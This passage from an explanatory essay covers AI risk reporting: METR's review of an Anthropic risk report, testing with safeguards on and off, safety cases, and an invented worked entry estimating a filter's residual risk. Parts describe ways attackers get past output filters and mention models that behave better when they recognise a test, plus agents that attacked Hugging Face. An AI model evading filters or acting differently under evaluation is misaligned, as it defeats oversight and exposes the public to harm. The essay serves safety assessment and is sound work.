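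Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because it had too few participants, insufficiently detailed answer options and poorly framed questions. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey. METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

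METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. But its own tests since the release of Claude Opus 4.6 had indicated that the model could not do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field. Readers needed to know both that the rating was probably right and that the report had not shown why, which a single verdict of "agree" or "disagree" could not convey.

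METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the material METR had beyond the public report: an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research, and the survey questions. With this material, reviewers can find miscounted answers, gaps in the reasoning, and conclusions that go beyond the data. METR published a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to change the report in response. It recommended that readers use the first version, which assessed the report as METR had received it.

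Reviewers who work mainly from a company's documents are much less likely to find something the company has overlooked. The classifier gap was still open when Anthropic published the February report. METR did not review the chemical and biological section in May, but an outsider reviewing that section in February would have found no mention of the feedback platforms. To find the gap, the reviewer would have needed a list of every route by which people reach the models and a way to check whether the classifiers ran on each one.

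For the August report, Anthropic gave a reviewer much wider access by letting Mythos 5, one of its own models, search internal messages, documents and code to check whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. According to the review, one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and Anthropic could have published a general description of an incident that it had redacted completely. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but did not fully address them before releasing the report. A model trained by a company is not an independent reviewer, especially of whether that company's models can be trusted, but Mythos 5 could search records that METR had not seen.

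Anthropic's policy sensibly requires outside reviewers to have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and it lets them publish their disagreements, though not confidential information. But Anthropic must obtain such a review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The company itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. About once a year, it also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its procedures, but that check does not cover whether the safeguards worked.

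Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern Anthropic, has also been able to request an outside review of any risk report. It did not request one for the August report.

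## What a report on an untested AI safety measure should contain

Anthropic had tested its classifiers by February 2026, but its risk report that month omitted the platforms where they were not running. A standard form with a field for where a measure is running might have prompted someone to check. Since March 2025, researchers, an industry body and OpenAI have proposed standards that include most of the other fields the form would need.

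### Tests with the safeguards off and on

A developer can test what a model can do with its safeguards off, or whether people can still get dangerous help from it with the safeguards on. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should run both tests and report both results.

A *pre-mitigation* model refuses no requests, so testing it gives an estimate of the harm someone could do after getting past every safeguard. A *post-mitigation* model has the same refusal training and filters as the one customers use. Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so they may have to make a version without safeguards for the test.

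The two results together support different decisions:

| Safeguards off | Safeguards on | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities | Refuses dangerous requests | Probably safe to release, even for download |
| No dangerous abilities | Often complies | Possibly safe now, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous abilities | Refuses dangerous requests | Possibly safe on the developer's own servers, with restrictions and protection against theft |
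| Dangerous abilities | Often complies | Not safe to deploy in any form without stronger safeguards |

The second row describes a cheap opportunity, because the developer can repair a faulty filter before a more capable model depends on it.

Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely published test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI compared the two in detail for its o1 model. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its models for knowledge of weapons, but did not report how often those versions still refused or any results with safeguards on. Google tested only the safeguarded Gemini 1.5 and said that it refused more often than earlier models, but gave no rate. Meta published one sentence about weapons, without specifying which version it had tested, and its supposedly unguarded models still refused some requests in hacking tests. DeepSeek reported no safety tests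 for its V3 model. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, possibly because companies gave them no other access.

That review is from March 2025, before the final version of the EU's Code of Practice made the comparison part of its model report. The problem the review describes can still occur in any single figure. A model that scores 5% on a test of weapons knowledge may know very little, or it may know a lot and have refused to answer.

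A reader can tell these cases apart only if the developer states which safeguards were on. This is one of the criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Developers should also give the exact version of the model, the number of test runs and the uncertainty in the result. They should say what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they wrote that down before the test.

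McCaslin and colleagues point out that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. A developer could meet every criterion with a weak test, although readers would notice the weakness much more easily.

### From test results to an estimate of risk

A list of active safeguards does not show how much each one contributes. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, describes in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) how developers try to find out. They test safeguards one at a time to locate the weak ones, then together, because safeguards that work separately can fail in combination. For example, a filter that checks replies and a tool that compresses files for download may each pass their own tests, but a user who asks for a reply as a compressed file may get it past the filter.

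The choice of testers affects the result. A company's own staff know the system best but may share its builders' blind spots, while outside specialists have seen other companies' mistakes. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, for example by lifting the limit on how many requests they can send. A safeguard that survives such a test probably deserves more credit than one that survived a test with ordinary access.

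Some developers use test results to estimate residual risk by comparing the safeguarded system with a baseline that has no safeguards. They combine the test data with expert estimates of how many people might attempt the harm and how much time they would spend on it. They then run a *sensitivity analysis*, changing one input at a time to see which affects the estimate most. The Frontier Model Forum calls this work exploratory and sets no minimum standard for it.

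These methods mostly concern a product's outside users, but a company's own staff often work with a more dangerous version. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a guide to this problem. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Employees may also use "helpful-only" versions without the usual filters, and a filter on the public chatbot doesn't protect against an employee who misuses one.

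The guide separates harm a model causes on its own initiative from harm by insiders, and recommends evidence about means, motive and opportunity for each. For insiders, the evidence on opportunity includes what the company logs and how many people have each level of access. An assessor also needs those counts to work out how much of a model's use a safeguard covers. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

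### Who accepts the remaining risk

Someone has to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, and in older industries that person's name is on record. Since 1965, British nuclear engineers have written *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares these with the versions that AI researchers have sketched. It argues that the AI versions focus too much on whether a finished model passes its tests and neglect developers' earlier decisions, such as what to leave out of the training data.

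They recommend two established practices. A *hazard log* tracks each hazard and what people are doing about it. A *risk owner* decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. Without real risk management, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision somebody has already made.

A report can easily list safety measures without showing how well they work. In one example, a model learns about weapons from its training data, and the developer cannot remove all of that knowledge. The developer trains the model on human ratings of its answers, which only partly fixes the problem, and then adds another kind of safety training to address the remaining risk. The risk owner can accept the side effects. The example describes these measures clearly but doesn't estimate how much risk each one removes, so a risk owner could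 not tell from it whether more measures are needed.

In their 2025 paper on reporting both sets of results, Bowen and colleagues argued that safety cases were not enough, because a developer could stop testing once it had one compelling argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers keep a safety case up to date until the system goes out of service. An AI developer can easily satisfy both sides by reporting both sets of results and revising them as the evidence changes.

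OpenAI took up the idea after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The paper describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because OpenAI doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

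The proposal gives more detail about people's responsibilities than about evidence. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of a finished model.

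OpenAI already had a similar rule for its staff. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff should pause an activity when monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI uses its own reviewers, so outsiders can learn from the procedure who is responsible, but not whether the evidence was good enough.

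### The fields of one entry

The table combines these proposals into a standard entry for a single safeguard. Its last column gives the source of each field, and "Synthesis" marks the parts that none of the proposals contains in this form.

| Field | What to write | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Who could get hurt, and how the model would contribute | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Measure and its state | What the measure does, and whether it is planned, in operation but untested, tested under artificial conditions or demonstrated in use | Naming the active measures: McCaslin and colleagues. The four states: synthesis |
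| Coverage | The share of use that passes through the measure, and the routes that bypass it | Synthesis, using access counts like those in the guide by Delaney and colleagues |
| Evidence | The number and kind of tests, the uncertainty, and who ran them | McCaslin and colleagues, Frontier Model Forum |
| Known limitations | Conditions in which the measure fails or nobody has tested it | The EU's Code of Practice |
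| Residual risk | The risk with and without credit for the measure, next to the limit | Both results: Bowen and colleagues. The limit alongside them: synthesis |
| Deciding test | The result that would settle whether the measure earns credit, and the date by which it is due | Synthesis, extending the rule on what would prove a conclusion wrong |
| If it fails | What happens, how quickly, and who is responsible | Feakins and colleagues, IT之家 |

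Here is the entry for an invented output filter on a company's chatbot. The company's limit is 20% of the unmitigated risk.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | A person with basic scientific training uses the chatbot to learn how to make a biological weapon |
| Measure and its state | A filter reads each reply and blocks such instructions. In operation since 1 November. Tested under artificial conditions, not demonstrated in use |
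| Coverage | 90% of replies. The filter does not run on a service for business customers |
| Evidence | The company's own team made 300 hostile requests, using variations on ten methods. The filter stopped them all |
| Known limitations | Not tested in languages other than English, or against people who study it for weeks |
| Residual risk | Without credit, 100% of the unmitigated risk. With credit, 10.9% if the trials were independent, or about 33% if only the ten methods count. **Not shown to be below the limit** |
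| Deciding test | By 31 March, an outside team spends 400 hours attacking the chatbot with the filter on and off, using at least 26 unrelated methods. The filter must stop them all |
| If it fails | The head of safety, who accepted the remaining risk, stops the chatbot answering detailed biology questions within 24 hours. The same happens if the date passes without a result |

### How the filter's figures work

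The 10.9% depends on how often the filter fails and how many replies it reads.

The filter stopped all 300 test attacks, so the company can claim with 95% confidence that it fails against fewer than about 1% of attacks, provided the trials were independent and resembled real attacks. A quick way to approximate this upper limit is to divide three by the number of trials without a failure.

The filter can stop only the replies it reads, so coverage limits its effect:

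**residual share = 1 − coverage × effectiveness = 1 − 0.90 × 0.99 = 10.9%**

Ten percentage points of that come from replies the filter never sees, and only 0.9 from replies it reads and wrongly allows. A simple sensitivity analysis shows what the company should work on:

| Change | Coverage | Effectiveness | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99% | 10.9% |
| A perfect filter | 90% | 100% | 10% |
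| The filter runs almost everywhere | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| Half of all dangerous requests use the unfiltered service | 50% | 99% | 50.5% |

More work on the filter would reduce the remaining risk by almost nothing, while extending it to the business service could cut that risk by about four-fifths. The formula uses the share of dangerous use that the filter covers. As the last row shows, the share of ordinary traffic it covers can be a misleading substitute, because people who want to avoid a filter will look for a service without one. The company therefore has to guess where dangerous replies will occur, even though it can count its replies overall.

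The test cannot support a figure as precise as 10.9%, and nobody knows the unmitigated risk that the percentage applies to. But if the company had written only "low", readers could not have seen that most of the remaining risk came from the unfiltered service, or disputed the assumption that produced the figure. A developer can reduce the false precision by writing "about a tenth" and always printing the less favourable estimate beside it.

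That does not fully answer the objection, because a journalist or official may copy the smaller figure and leave out the rest. For some harms, there is also nothing sensible to count. Feakins and colleagues note that most safety cases for misaligned AI rely on qualitative argument, and that safety engineers also accept this kind of argument. If a developer has no trials that resemble the danger, explaining why it does not know is more informative than giving a percentage.

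### Why attackers break the calculation

The 1% bound depends on each trial being an independent draw from the attacks the filter will face in use, but attackers do not choose their attacks that way.

The company's 300 requests were variations on ten methods, such as asking for the instructions as part of a story. If the filter recognises a method, it will probably stop every variation, so the test may amount to only about ten independent trials. Ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 26%. Effectiveness could then be as low as 74%, which leaves about 33% of the unmitigated risk, well above the limit.

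Real attackers also get more than one attempt, so even a low failure rate per attempt can let a persistent person through. Later attempts are likely to be better, because attackers can learn from each refusal what the filter blocks. Once a method works, it will probably work again for the person who found it and for anyone who reads about it online. For those people, the filter's failure rate is close to 100%, although the company's test results have not changed.

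The calculated upper bound on the failure rate applies only to attacks like those in the test, and attackers can invent others. Bowen and colleagues therefore describe tests with safeguards on as giving only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do. Running 3,000 variations on the same ten methods would make the upper bound ten times lower without making the filter any safer.

To meet the 20% limit with 90% coverage, the filter has to stop about 89% of attacks. Stopping every attack in 26 independent trials is enough to show that with 95% confidence. The deciding test in the entry therefore requires 26 unrelated attack methods, and it gives outsiders time to learn from their failures. The test is still an approximation, because testers cannot draw their methods at random from everything attackers will ever think of.

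The company should also report how long skilled people spent trying to get past the filter and whether they succeeded. The Frontier Model Forum lists the effort needed to defeat a safeguard among the inputs to an estimate of residual risk, and warns that effectiveness can decline as attackers find new methods. A result of "no success in 400 hours, as of March" gives readers a better idea of the protection than a failure rate does. The report should include the date because the result will become outdated.

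A similar problem affects safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is, however many trials the developer runs. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels of recognition that would block further progress.

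### What to publish

The entry contains information an attacker would want. It names a service without a filter and discloses that nobody has tested the filter in other languages. Companies often give the risk of helping attackers as a reason to publish very little about their safeguards.

The proposals address this problem by giving some readers more detail than others. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. Delaney and colleagues want developers to give regulators evidence about insider threats in a confidential annex, because a public description of the defences could help a dishonest employee plan around them. For the filter, the names of the unfiltered service and the untested languages belong in the annex. The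 public version can still give the filter's state, the number of trials, who ran them, the rating and the date of the deciding test, none of which would help an attacker much.

Coverage is the hardest field to divide in this way. Readers need it more than any other figure, but an attacker who sees "90%" learns that one reply in ten is unfiltered and that the gap is worth looking for. The company could tell the regulator at once and the public after closing the gap, but until then the public would be relying on a rating that the company knew to be incomplete, as happened for months with Anthropic's classifiers.

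Third parties also provide less protection than they appear to. They may lack the staff to check what they receive, and if their access depends on the company's goodwill, they have a reason to soften their criticism. The public statement should therefore specify what the third party examined, since "we reviewed the evidence" could mean that it repeated the tests or only read a summary.

### Whether refusing credit does harm

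The invented filter stopped every attack in its test, but the entry still rates the risk as not shown to be below the limit. A competitor with no filter would get much the same headline rating. Safeguards also cost money. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A company that gets no recognition for such spending might reasonably delay adding safeguards.

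The entry reduces this problem by showing a customer or regulator more than the headline: one company has a working filter with promising results, and the other has nothing. The first company can also earn full credit within months by passing the deciding test, which gives companies a reason to test safeguards as well as install them. An assessor who thinks this is too strict can give partial credit based on the cautious end of the evidence. That would put the filter's residual risk at 33%, and the company still could not claim to be under the limit.

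This works well for filters, which people can attack hundreds of times in a day. It works much less well for safeguards against rare events, or for early training choices whose effects are hard to separate from everything else. Developers might then favour measures that are easy to test over measures that protect people better. A small company may also be unable to afford 400 hours of attacks by outside testers. Regulators could pay for shared testing, but until somebody does, the rule will favour large developers.

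The other danger is that readers stop noticing the rating if every new safeguard is "not shown to be below the limit". Assessors can partly avoid this by using different words for different situations. If the filter covered only 70% of dangerous use, even a perfect one would leave 30% of the risk, and the entry should say "above the limit even if the filter works as claimed". Readers should then expect the company to extend the filter, whereas "not shown to be below the limit" means that evidence is missing and they should expect a test.

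Better wording does little good if the company never runs the test. More than half of the confirmatory drug trials that were complete or due by September 2021 had been late, even though a regulator was asking for the results. The invented entry therefore treats a missed date as a failed test, much as OpenAI's automatic pause takes effect when nobody answers an alert. A company that would have to switch off part of its product on 1 April if the test were unfinished would have a strong reason to finish it before then.

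The company would also have a strong reason to move the date, so someone outside it would need the power to refuse. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, describes the newest industry proposal, a plan by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. The plan does not settle how anyone would enforce this or what role governments would have, which leaves open whether an outsider could refuse. OpenAI also wants to base the levels partly on a measure of how well a model predicts text, but InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify the figures the company has published for its own models.
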